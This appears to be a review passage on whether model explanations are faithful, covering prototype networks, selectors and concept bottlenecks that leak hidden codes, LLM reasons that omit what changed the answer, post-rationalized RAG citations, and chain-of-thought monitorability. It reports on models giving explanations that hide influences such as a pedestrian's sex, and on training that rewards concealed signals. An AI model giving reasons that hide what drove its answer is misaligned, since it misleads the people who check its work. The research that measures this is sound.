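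Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier user studies. Explanations clearly helped in five, the same five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. This pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because they already knew the results of the studies they classified. They also limit their claim to single decisions. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on lakes to recognise ducks needs a faithful explanation, even if it doesn't help verify a particular label.

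### What the disagreement turns on

Some of the dispute is about what explanations are for, but much of it depends on four questions of fact:

- Does the displayed prototype, concept or reason decide the answer? Rudin's case for built-in explanations assumes that it does. Sceptics expect some of the information to reach the answer without appearing in the explanation.
- Do the explainer and the model make the same mistakes? A comparator that shares a classifier's features and training data may often accept the same wrong answers.
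- What does training do to explanations? Rewarding correct answers might also improve the reasons that lead to them, or it might favour any reason that raises the score, including one with a hidden code.
- Do people who see the explanation catch more of the model's errors? Fok and Weld expect this only where the explanation makes the answer easier to check. Sarkar fears that explanations will make people more confident in wrong answers.

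## Whether the displayed prototype or concept is what decides

A prototype network displays a patch of the new photograph, a patch from a training photograph and a similarity score. The score contributes to the answer because the last layer adds it to the other scores. But experiments have found that the score can be high for reasons other than the patches looking alike, and that it can depend on parts of the photograph outside the displayed patch. Someone who sees two birds' heads side by side may assume otherwise. Systems that select features or predict concepts have a related weakness called leakage, in which information can reach the answer through the explanation without appearing in it.

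### Patches that are close but look different

ProtoPNet matches image patches by comparing their vectors, but a person judges the match by looking at the pictures. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that matched patches explain a decision only if patches that are close in the network's feature space look similar to a person, and vice versa. Otherwise the viewer has to make sense of the vectors themselves, which come from layers that nobody can interpret. Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on the CUB-200 birds and found exceptions in both directions.

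To find close patches that look different, they added noise to photographs to make a prototype match the wrong place. The noise was too faint for a person to notice. In one example, the network had matched a prototypical head to the bird's head. With the noise, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. It still named the right species, so a user would have seen a correct answer with an absurd reason. They tried this on 200 photographs that each network classified correctly, using the five best-matching prototypes in each. They could shift the match for at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

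Noise like this does not arise by accident, so the result is little evidence about ordinary photographs. Another of their experiments is closer to a problem that could occur in practice. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, and the traces it leaves are usually hard to see. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 species alone, as might happen when a collection combines pictures from different sources. They tested each network with the same species compressed, and again with none compressed. The table gives accuracy in percent, with an ordinary ProtoPNet for comparison.

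| Underlying network | No compression in training or test | Half the species compressed in training and test | Half the species compressed in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 |
| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 |

With the ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 35 points when the test photographs were no longer compressed. The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so accuracy on the species with compressed training photographs must have dropped by about 71 points. The networks had learned to treat compression as evidence about the species. This probably also explains why they did 2.6 to 4.7 points better than ordinary ProtoPNets while the compression was present.

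The explanations did not reveal this. On compressed photographs of birds, the networks displayed pairs of patches that a person would also call similar. Without the compression, the same patches scored much lower, and different prototypes often scored highest. Someone can spot the word "portable" on an X-ray and remove the prototype that matches it, but compression affects the whole picture and does not show up as a patch.

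Changes to training reduced both problems. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species, the networks' accuracy with and without compression differed by less than 2 points. The similarity scores also became steadier, though some of the odd behaviour remained. Training the networks to withstand faint noise cut the share of photographs with a movable prototype to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy fell to 56.3% and 58.8%. The researchers still think prototype networks usually give understandable reasons, but they worry more about medical images, where a viewer may not recognise an absurd match.

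In a more extreme example, Baniecki and Biecek deliberately manipulated a bird classifier, a ProtoViT, so that its prototypes were parts of cars, and it still had an accuracy of 85%. Its explanations attributed a bird's species to a resemblance between part of the bird and part of a car. Designers are unlikely to run into this by chance, but the example shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes make sense. A network can base its calculation on prototypes without using anything that a person sees in them. Most people would notice a car among the reasons, though Baniecki and Biecek warn that it may be harder to notice when the display shows only small patches.

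### Evidence from outside the box

The box around a matched patch raises a separate problem. Each cell in ProtoPNet's grid corresponds to a patch of the photograph, but the layers that fill the cell combine information from a wider area. The cell's vector can therefore depend on pixels well outside the patch. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. Their test has three steps:

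1. For each test photograph, they find the prototype with the highest score and draw the box that a user would see.
2. They make small changes to the pixels outside the box, chosen to lower that prototype's score, and leave the inside untouched.
3. They run the network again and compare the score, the position of the box and the predicted species with the originals.

ProtoPNet's match score fell by 23.7% on average, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The score could not have changed if all the evidence for the match were inside the box.

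Sacha and colleagues tested three other designs. TesNet measures similarity in a different way, ProtoPool lets species share prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Janusz and colleagues later reported results for ProtoViT, their own ProtoQuant, and InfoDisent, another design that leaves a trained image network unchanged. The first four rows of the table come from Sacha and colleagues, and the rest come from Janusz and colleagues. "Change in box" is the share of the two boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them. All figures are percentages.

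| Design | Fall in similarity | Change in box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (2018) | 23.7 | 24.0 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet (2021) | 3.4 | 16.0 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoTree (2021) | 6.5 | 27.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoPool (2022) | 11.2 | 31.8 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| InfoDisent (2024) | 0.11 | 0.37 | 83.66 | 67.21 |
| ProtoViT (2024) | 2.92 | 21.68 | 85.40 | 82.80 |
| ProtoQuant with ConvNeXt-Tiny (2026) | 6.80 | 11.72 | 87.92 | 86.19 |
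| ProtoQuant with DeiT-Small (2026) | 0.07 | 20.30 | 85.21 | 84.86 |

Newer designs mostly did better. With DeiT-Small, ProtoQuant's top score hardly changed and its accuracy fell by only 0.35 points, although its box still moved considerably. Janusz and colleagues blame the movement on current methods of drawing the box. It is hard to say how much of the progress is due to the prototype designs, because the underlying networks changed too. The first four rows all use a ResNet-34. When Sacha and colleagues used an older network, VGG-16, in ProtoPNet, the fall in similarity shrank from 23.7% to 7.0%, probably because each cell in that network draws on a smaller area of the image.

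The most revealing results come from InfoDisent, where the best-matching prototype was part of the calculation but did not decide the answer. After changes outside the box, that prototype kept almost exactly the same score and place, yet accuracy fell by more than 16 points. The changes raised the scores of prototypes for other species, and on average about 14 more of them scored above the displayed one. A user shown only the top match would have seen nearly the same explanation before and after, often with a different species attached.

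These results come from changes chosen to do damage, and ordinary variation in backgrounds would probably have a smaller effect. Carretero and colleagues report a gentler test, which adds random noise and checks whether each prototype still marks the same body part. ProtoPNet scored 56.7 out of 100, a 2025 design called LucidPPN scored 66.3, their own OPAL scored 75.9 and PIP-Net scored 89.7. They also measured how consistently a prototype marks one body part across different photographs. LucidPPN scored highest, at 71.2, but it had help from a separate network that finds parts. OPAL scored 50.5, PIP-Net 49.8 and ProtoPNet 28.3. Someone who sees a prototype mark a beak in one photograph may therefore be wrong to assume that it marks the beak in the next.

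Sacha and colleagues also changed the training to keep more of the evidence inside the box. The network processes each training photograph twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's box blacked out, and is penalised for any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. With both measures, the fall in ProtoPNet's similarity shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, and its accuracy now fell only from 76.5% to 74.0%. The random rectangles alone cut the fall in similarity to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. Adding the penalty brought that accuracy back down to 76.5% and made training take about 40% longer.

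Another approach is to try to show more accurately which pixels the network used. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, mention criticism of how ProtoPNet and ProtoTree display their prototypes. In their own evaluation, they use a method that traces each similarity score back through the network to the pixels that produced it. This may well be more accurate than a box, but it is still an after-the-fact explanation of the score. Rudin's objection to such explanations therefore applies to part of a model that was designed to avoid them.

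### Selectors that send a code

In some models, a selector network picks the important features and a predictor network receives only those. The predictor can still detect which features the selector has hidden, and that pattern can encode the answer, so the values of the displayed features may not decide the prediction. This is how L2X could classify a handwritten digit from the position of a single pixel.

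A small invented example shows why training can reward such a code. A system has to distinguish flu, anaemia and diabetes using three results: temperature, iron and blood sugar. Suppose that a correct diagnosis requires all three, and that training charges a penalty of 0.1 for each result the selector shows. An honest selector pays 0.3 per patient. A different selector, which can read the whole record, works out the diagnosis itself and shows only one result:

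| Diagnosis | Temperature | Iron | Blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | shown | hidden | hidden |
| Anaemia | hidden | shown | hidden |
| Diabetes | hidden | hidden | shown |

The predictor learns to ignore the number and use the pattern. Its answers are as accurate as before, but the penalty is now only 0.1, so training favors the code. The explanations would look sensible, since temperature seems a good reason for diagnosing flu. But the code would work equally well if the selector showed blood sugar for flu and temperature for diabetes. Jethani and colleagues' proof covers this kind of code, in which each label has its own feature. Larger inputs allow many more messages, since a selector can show or hide ten features in 1,024 ways.

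Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove in *Hide&Seek* that leakage can occur more widely, including when there are more labels than features or when the answer is a number. Their example is a system that predicts a café's profit, which depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at 20°C or above. Temperature matters every day because it determines which other features count.

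Many systems replace a hidden feature with zero. The selector can hide the temperature on warm days, and the predictor can learn that a temperature of zero means "20°C or above", since real readings of exactly zero are too rare to cause confusion. A selector that doesn't leak shows four features on a warm day and three on a cold one, but the leaking selector shows three on both. If 60% of days are warm, leaking lowers the average from 3.6 features to 3 with no loss of accuracy. The café's owner would read that temperature had nothing to do with the profit on 60% of days, although the predictor used it on those days too.

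Temperature is what Ellinson and colleagues call a switch feature, meaning that only the range it falls in matters, not its exact value. They show that a system can score better in training by hiding a switch feature whenever that feature is in its most common range. A system may not learn to do this in training, or it may learn to hide the feature even more often.

One experiment tested this in practice on data with 11 random features. The sign of the eleventh, the switch, determined which of two formulas produced the answer. Each sign occurs half the time, so a leaking system could hide the switch in half of all cases. Each system ran 20 times on each of three such tasks. L2X identified the switch as important about 58% of the time, and INVASE, a similar system, about 51%. INVASE found 83% to 90% of all the important features, but it would have found more than 99% if it had always listed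 the switch. Almost all of its omissions were therefore of the switch, which its predictor was using.

### Two repairs for selectors

The selector and predictor networks can develop a code only if they learn it together, so Jethani and colleagues' repair, REAL-x, trains them separately. The predictor first learns to answer from randomly chosen sets of features, which contain no code. It is then held fixed while the selector learns which features the predictor needs. In Ellinson and colleagues' tests, REAL-x identified the switch feature every time.

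Separate training makes prediction harder because the predictor must work with any set of features the selector might choose. Eleven features give 2,048 possible sets, and 23 give more than 8 million. Training is also slower. REAL-x took 76 seconds on the artificial data, compared with 5 seconds for Ellinson and colleagues' system, which is also called Hide&Seek.

Hide&Seek trains the selector and predictor together but replaces hidden values with random ones. If the selector hides the temperature on a 28°C day, the predictor might receive 12°C, drawn from the temperatures in the data. The predictor's input no longer shows whether a value was hidden, so hiding the temperature lowers accuracy.

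In practice, Hide&Seek does not simply show or hide a feature. The selector gives each feature a weight *m* between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives a mixture:

value received = *m* × true value + (1 − *m*) × random value

If the weight were 0.25, the predictor would receive 0.25 × 28 + 0.75 × 12 = 16°C. Training rewards accurate answers and low weights. The system lists a feature as important only if its weight is above 0.5, so a feature with a weight of 0.4 would not appear on the list even though some of its value would reach the predictor.

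The proof that leakage is impossible applies to a stricter version, in which the selector shows or hides each feature completely and the replacements fit the features that remain visible. Hide&Seek draws each replacement separately, so it could combine a temperature of 5°C with record sales of iced tea, and a predictor that had learned how rare this is could detect that the temperature was fake. This would be much harder to learn than what a zero means, and Ellinson and colleagues saw no sign of it. In its median run on the artificial data, Hide&Seek identified the switch feature every time. With strongly correlated features, it still did so in more than 99.4% of cases on average.

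Preventing leakage does not ensure that the selector picks the right features. Ellinson and colleagues also tested Hide&Seek on real credit-card records, generating the answers with their own formulas so that they knew which features mattered. On the three tasks with a switch feature, Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the important features, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. The records contain many closely related columns, such as the bills for consecutive months, which may have made it hard to tell which column mattered.

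### Hidden information in concept values

A concept bottleneck always passes on a value for every concept, so it cannot convey extra information by omitting some of them, but it can do so through the values themselves. Suppose two sparrow species both have brown wings, and the concept encoder gives "brown wings" a value of 0.9 for clay-colored sparrows and 0.7 for Brewer's sparrows. A user would read both values as "yes", but the label predictor receives the exact numbers and can use them to tell the species apart.

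Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. To measure leakage, we can ask how much the predicted concept values reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts:

leakage = uncertainty about the answer given the true concepts − uncertainty about the answer given the true concepts and the predicted values

If the two sparrows are equally common and brown wings are the only concept, knowing the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. The values 0.9 and 0.7 remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit. If the encoder gave 10% of the birds of each species the other species' value, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and the leakage would be 0.53 bits. If it gave both species 0.9, there would be no leakage.

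*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models do not restrict information the way their name suggests. Training encourages each value to predict its concept, but doesn't stop it from containing other information. Koh and colleagues' bird model used 112 concepts. If each value could be slightly high or slightly low without changing its apparent meaning, together they could in principle carry 112 extra bits, and picking one of 200 species takes less than 8.

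How much leakage occurs probably depends on training, as it does with selectors. In joint training, errors in the answer also update the encoder, so it can learn to add useful information to the concept values, and the label predictor can learn to use it. In independent training, the label predictor is trained on true concept values instead of the encoder's output, so it can't learn to use such information. In sequential training, the label predictor is trained on the encoder's output and could learn to use extra information, but the encoder isn't trained to add any. Koh and colleagues' results fit this account, since joint training identified birds more accurately than the other two methods. Leakage may not be the only reason, because joint training might also have produced better features.

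Rounding every value to "yes" or "no" would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 but would not rule out leakage, because an encoder could still learn to mark a species with a consistent error on an unimportant concept. Rounding would also discard real uncertainty, such as a value of 0.5 for a wing hidden behind a leaf.

### Whether some leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage starts from incomplete concept lists. Suppose a model has to distinguish lizards from salamanders, and its only concepts are "four legs" and "tail", which both animals have. If the concept values contain nothing else, the model can only guess, however good its image network is. Adding "scales" to the list would solve this, but designers often do not know what is missing or have no labels for it. Without another path to the answer, the model can do better than guessing only if the concept values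 also contain information about the scales. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is necessary when the list is incomplete.

This is a convincing argument about accuracy. Whether the leakage is harmless depends on what happens when someone corrects a concept, because typing in a new value erases whatever else the old one contained. Suppose that the model has learned the following values, again invented:

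| Animal | "Tail" | "Four legs" | Tail minus legs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 | lizard |
| Salamander | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.10 | salamander |

Every concept rounds to "yes" and every answer is right. If a user then confirms that a lizard in a photograph has four legs and sets that value to 1, the difference becomes 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, and the answer changes to "salamander". The answer is now wrong, even though the user entered nothing false. If the user also confirms the tail, both values are 1 and the difference is zero, which favors neither answer.

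Corrections to a leaky model can therefore do harm, and a partial correction can be the most confusing because it mixes true values with coded ones. When Koh and colleagues supplied the true concept values to one version of their X-ray model, which gave the concepts very little weight in training, its error rose slightly. But other versions improved greatly after only two corrections. They may well have contained some leakage too, so leakage does not always spoil interventions.

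Leakage should count as harmless only if the model passes Espinosa Zarlenga's intervention test when users correct one or two concepts, in any order, as well as when they correct all of them. A model tested only with all concepts corrected might still mislead a radiologist who has time to check only two concepts.

To protect the extra information, the model can store it in separate, unnamed values that users leave alone. In the example, the model could keep its information about scales while the user confirms the legs. This is more open than hiding the information in "tail", because the display can at least show that unnamed evidence contributed to the answer. But Koh and colleagues' objection to a second path still applies. If the unnamed values also contain the old, mistaken estimate of a concept, correcting that concept may have little effect.

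Even when leakage does not harm interventions, it makes the answer harder to check. The display shows four legs and a tail as the reasons for classifying the animal as a lizard. Both concepts are right and the answer may be too, but the evidence that ruled out a salamander is missing. A user who saw only the display should conclude that the model could not distinguish a lizard from a salamander.

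### What "faithful by design" guarantees

The design of these systems guarantees that the answer is computed from the prototype scores, the selected features or the concept values, so someone who has all of them can repeat the last steps. A sentence written after the prediction does not offer this guarantee. This also makes it possible to delete a faulty prototype or correct a concept. However, the guarantee does not cover what a score measures, which pixels it came from or what else a value contains.

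It also requires the full list of scores, which can be too long to read. ProtoQuant, which did so well on the spatial test, classified 87.76% of the CUB-200 birds correctly with its whole codebook, but only 67.21% when Janusz and colleagues limited it to the ten prototypes with the largest weights for each species. The removed prototypes therefore determined whether the answer was right for at least a fifth of the photographs. Janusz and colleagues illustrate the model's explanations with its top three prototypes, which leave out much of this evidence. Further training with the shorter list raised accuracy with ten prototypes per species to 86.07%.

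Accuracy is a poor guide to which networks have these faults. When Carretero and colleagues removed two parts of OPAL that tie each prototype to a single place in the picture, accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but the consistency score fell from 50.5 to 40.3. In Sacha and colleagues' test, the same ProtoPNet design lost either 23.7% or 1.7% of its similarity score, depending on how they had trained it. How far people can trust an explanation therefore depends on the individual trained network, and they have to measure it by changing the background, replacing hidden features or correcting concepts one at a time.

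## Whether written reasons and citations report what moved the answer

A language model can mention anything in its written reasons and leave anything out. To test whether the reasons are accurate, researchers change something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasons mention what they changed.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, asked the language model Qwen2.5-72B whether a short text implied that an older man was outdoors. In the text, a man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. The model gave a 99.8% probability that the text left the question open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave a 93.8% probability that the man was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but the man had been sweeping the ground in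 the original text too. The explanation didn't mention the word "greyish", which was the only change.

An explanation written after the answer may correctly describe what caused it, even though the explanation had no effect on the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it and still leave out something important.

### Early results

In the best-known early version, the hint test, Miles Turpin and three colleagues found in 2023 that models' explanations often omitted cues that had pushed the models towards particular answers. Siegel and colleagues cite this work as evidence that explanations can systematically misrepresent the reasons for an answer.

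Madsen and colleagues instead asked models for explanations that could be tested directly. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a candidate for a senior software job. The researchers asked it to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would accept the candidate, and it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. The explanation passed because the model accepted the candidate when given the edited résumé in a new session. In the original session, the request for an acceptable résumé might itself have led the model to accept it. In other tests, they asked the model to list or black out the words it needed for its answer. The explanation failed if the model could still answer without those words.

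The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful type for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. The largest Llama 2's edits were reliable only on film reviews, and its word lists were reliable only on two other tasks. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not generally trust such explanations. These models are old and much weaker than current ones.

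### Counting what an explanation mentions

The simplest score for the inserted-word test is the share of answer-changing words that the explanation mentions. But a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole prompt, without showing which words mattered. A fair score also has to count how often the explanation mentions words that made no difference.

As an invented example, suppose researchers insert 1,000 words, one at a time, and 20 of them change the answer. The table compares three kinds of explanation.

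| Explanation | Mentions words that changed the answer | Mentions words that did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 of 20 (40%) | 49 of 980 (5%) | 35 points |
| Long | 17 of 20 (85%) | 490 of 980 (50%) | 35 points |
| Repeats the prompt | 20 of 20 (100%) | 980 of 980 (100%) | 0 points |

An earlier method measured the correlation between a word's effect and its appearance in the explanation. This gives no credit for repeating the prompt, but it favours short explanations when few words change the answer. In the example, the correlation is 0.21 for the short explanations and 0.10 for the long ones, although the difference is 35 points for both. This happens in practice, since only 1.4% of the inserted words changed Qwen's answer on one set of questions. Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each model for explanations of several lengths and combine the results into a single score.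 This score runs from 0.5, when mentions carry no information about which words mattered, to 1.

Researchers tested 75 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on questions about common sense and about whether one sentence implies another. Within each family of models, the larger ones gave more faithful explanations. Faithfulness also rose with accuracy on the questions.

This is encouraging, but on these questions there was little reason to hide how the model decided. Siegel and colleagues point out that an accurate model's true reason for its answer to such questions is probably also one that people find plausible. The trend may not hold when people would disapprove of the true reason. The score is also crude, since an explanation gets credit for containing the inserted word, regardless of what it says about that word.

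### Explanations that help predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from a different idea. If an explanation shows how a model makes decisions, it should help someone predict the model's answer in a similar case. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, which differs in at most two features.
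3. Another model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the new case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

They ran this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model. With GPT-5.2, for example, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. They had been wrong 27.5% of the time, so the explanations removed about 35% of their errors:

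share of errors removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Average gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points across the models giving the explanations, and from about 5 to 12 points across the predictors. Stronger predictors gained less because they guessed better without help. The results were similar when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

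Some of the improvement came from correcting a bias. Without explanations, the predictors expected the answer to change too often. One of them wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. Any sensible explanation might have that effect, even one with no connection to how the model decided.

To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Predictors did better with the model's own explanation in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of prediction errors, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other families. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that models from other families lack.

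The comparison also shows that this advantage is small. About nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the one it was explaining. The explanations may therefore help predictors mostly by giving a reasonable account of how a capable model would approach the question. Such an account is useful for prediction, but its usefulness is weaker evidence that the model is reporting its own reasoning.

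Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The sex of the pedestrians seems to have affected its choice, but the explanation did not mention it.

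Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this was a minor cause of errors for the two models they checked. For Gemma 3 27B, a perfect predictor could have avoided 91% of the errors, but the explanations removed only 35%.

The averages also hide large differences between topics. Explanations removed 43% of the errors on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from some models, including every model in the Gemma 3 family, made predictions worse.

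### How explanations can be both informative and incomplete

An explanation can include most of what matters and still leave out the factor that someone is looking for. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease mainly from chest pain and age, but the patient's sex sometimes changes the answer, and the model's explanation mentions only chest pain and age. With invented numbers, a predictor might guess the model's answer correctly in 70 of 100 similar cases without the explanation and 80 with it, because most changes in the answer follow from chest pain or age. The predictor could still be wrong in all five cases where sex changed the answer. The explanation would then do well in a prediction test but fail completely in a test that changed only the patient's sex.

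The two kinds of test also cover different influences. Hint tests use cues that should play no part in the reasoning, while the prediction test mostly uses ordinary facts about a case. Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests are becoming less useful because newer models are less likely to follow the hints. If a model ignores a hint, there is no influence for its explanation to omit. Ignoring the hint is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the model would mention some other improper influence.

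Whether an average is good enough depends on the purpose. A model's explanations can probably teach someone something about how it makes decisions in general, but someone who wants to know whether a particular diagnosis depended on the patient's sex cannot rely on an explanation that doesn't mention sex. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

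### Citations as explanations

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents become part of the prompt, so they can change the answer, and the chatbot cites some of them as the basis for its answer. A citation can therefore be wrong about what influenced the answer, just as a written reason can.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also contributed to it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model receives one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. The model may answer from its training and then look for a document that agrees, which is called post-rationalization.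 If it then cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the text looks the same as if the model had used the document. If it chooses the document by superficial word matching, it might even cite the one about nightlife.

To see how much word matching matters, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports nothing, so a model that had used the original document should have had no reason to cite the altered one. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document:

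- 57% of the time when the document was relevant but the model had not cited it before;
- 55% of the time when the model had cited it for something else;
- 12% of the time when it was a random document.

The figure of up to 57% comes from one model and one set of questions. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on four sets with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

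They also added a control, because a model might cite the altered document even without the planted words:

effect of planting = share citing the document with the words − share citing it without them

For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the second share is zero by design. The control matters a great deal for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of the document counts, the model cited these documents 79% to 90% of the time after planting, but it cited them every time without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen documents it already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the relevant statement, planting had an effect of 11 to 20 points.

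The table shows the main results, measured as the percentage of statements whose citation moved to a relevant but previously uncited document. Other researchers made Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search by training the same Qwen model to search for information, with rewards for correct answers.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
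| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

For the original model, the rate was about one in seven on two of the Wikipedia-based sets and one in eleven on the third. Training on correct answers didn't detectably improve it. The only statistically clear change was that R-Search got worse on web text. Khan and Bhuyan would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more but could have missed a smaller one. They attribute the result to the reward, which checks the final answer but not which passage the model cites. Their test gave every model the same five passages, so it doesn't show how the search models cite documents they find themselves.

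It isn't clear why these rates are so much lower than 57%. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the planted phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. That explains only part of the difference, because even if Command R+ had never cited the altered document in answers without the phrase, its overall rate would still have been at least 36%. The models, planted phrases and retrieval methods also differed.

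Both tests measure how easily a few matching words attract a citation, which is not a direct measure of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more innocent reading of their result. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this reading was reasonable.

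Evidence from inside a model supports the worry about word matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal numbers from one run to the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. Early in the calculation, the model represented the fact that the name "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and this strongly affected whether it cited the document. Its internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that deciding to cite can be a separate process from finding the answer, with the two running alongside each other. The documents were single sentences, so a model may work differently with longer ones.

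An unfaithful citation can still help a reader check an answer. As in Fok and Weld's maze, the reader can open the document and see whether it supports the statement, however the model found the answer. But Wallat and colleagues point out that this is hard with complicated legal or medical documents. A model that searches for a document to match its answer may also pass over documents that contradict it, so the reader would see support for the answer without learning that other sources disagree.

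### Whether necessary reasoning must be honest

In many of the tests that found unfaithful reasoning, the model could have answered without reasoning at all. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the failures. A model that has already reached an answer can write any justification for it. But if the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, they cannot be a justification added afterwards, so an observer should be able to learn from them how the model reached it.

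This is a strong defence of chains of thought, and it fits the arithmetic examples, where each written result feeds into the next step. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, accept that necessary reasoning cannot be mere rationalization, but they found that it can still leave out something that influenced the answer. They studied monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour, in this case whether a particular fact in the prompt influenced the answer.

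A model may need to reason about a problem but not about that fact. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of necessity. Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table. A "step" is one run of the network, which produces one small piece of text.

| Level | Requirement | Example: the influence of age on a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The model may be able to answer without reasoning. | The diagnosis is easy. |
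| 1 | The model needs the reasoning to reach the answer. | The model has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in a single step. |
| 2 | The fact cannot have its effect separately from the reasoning. | Age slightly biases the reasoning at many points. |
| 3.m | Dealing with the fact takes at least *m* steps in a row that are mainly devoted to it. | The model has to work out at length what the patient's age implies. |

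### Measuring what necessary reasoning omits

To measure monitorability, Bürger and colleagues run the same prompt many times with the fact and many times without it. They use three probabilities of getting a chosen answer, such as the correct diagnosis:

- p11, when the prompt includes the fact and the model reasons first;
- p01, when the prompt omits the fact and the model reasons first;
- p10, when the prompt includes the fact but the model must answer immediately.

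The difference p11 − p01 shows how much the fact raises the chance of that answer. Dividing it by p11 gives the minimum share of those answers that the fact must have influenced:

R = (p11 − p01) / p11

If the fact lowers the chance of the answer, R is set to zero. The articulation rate is the share of the same answers whose reasoning presents the fact as an influence. The monitorability score compares the two:

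score = min(1, articulation rate / R)

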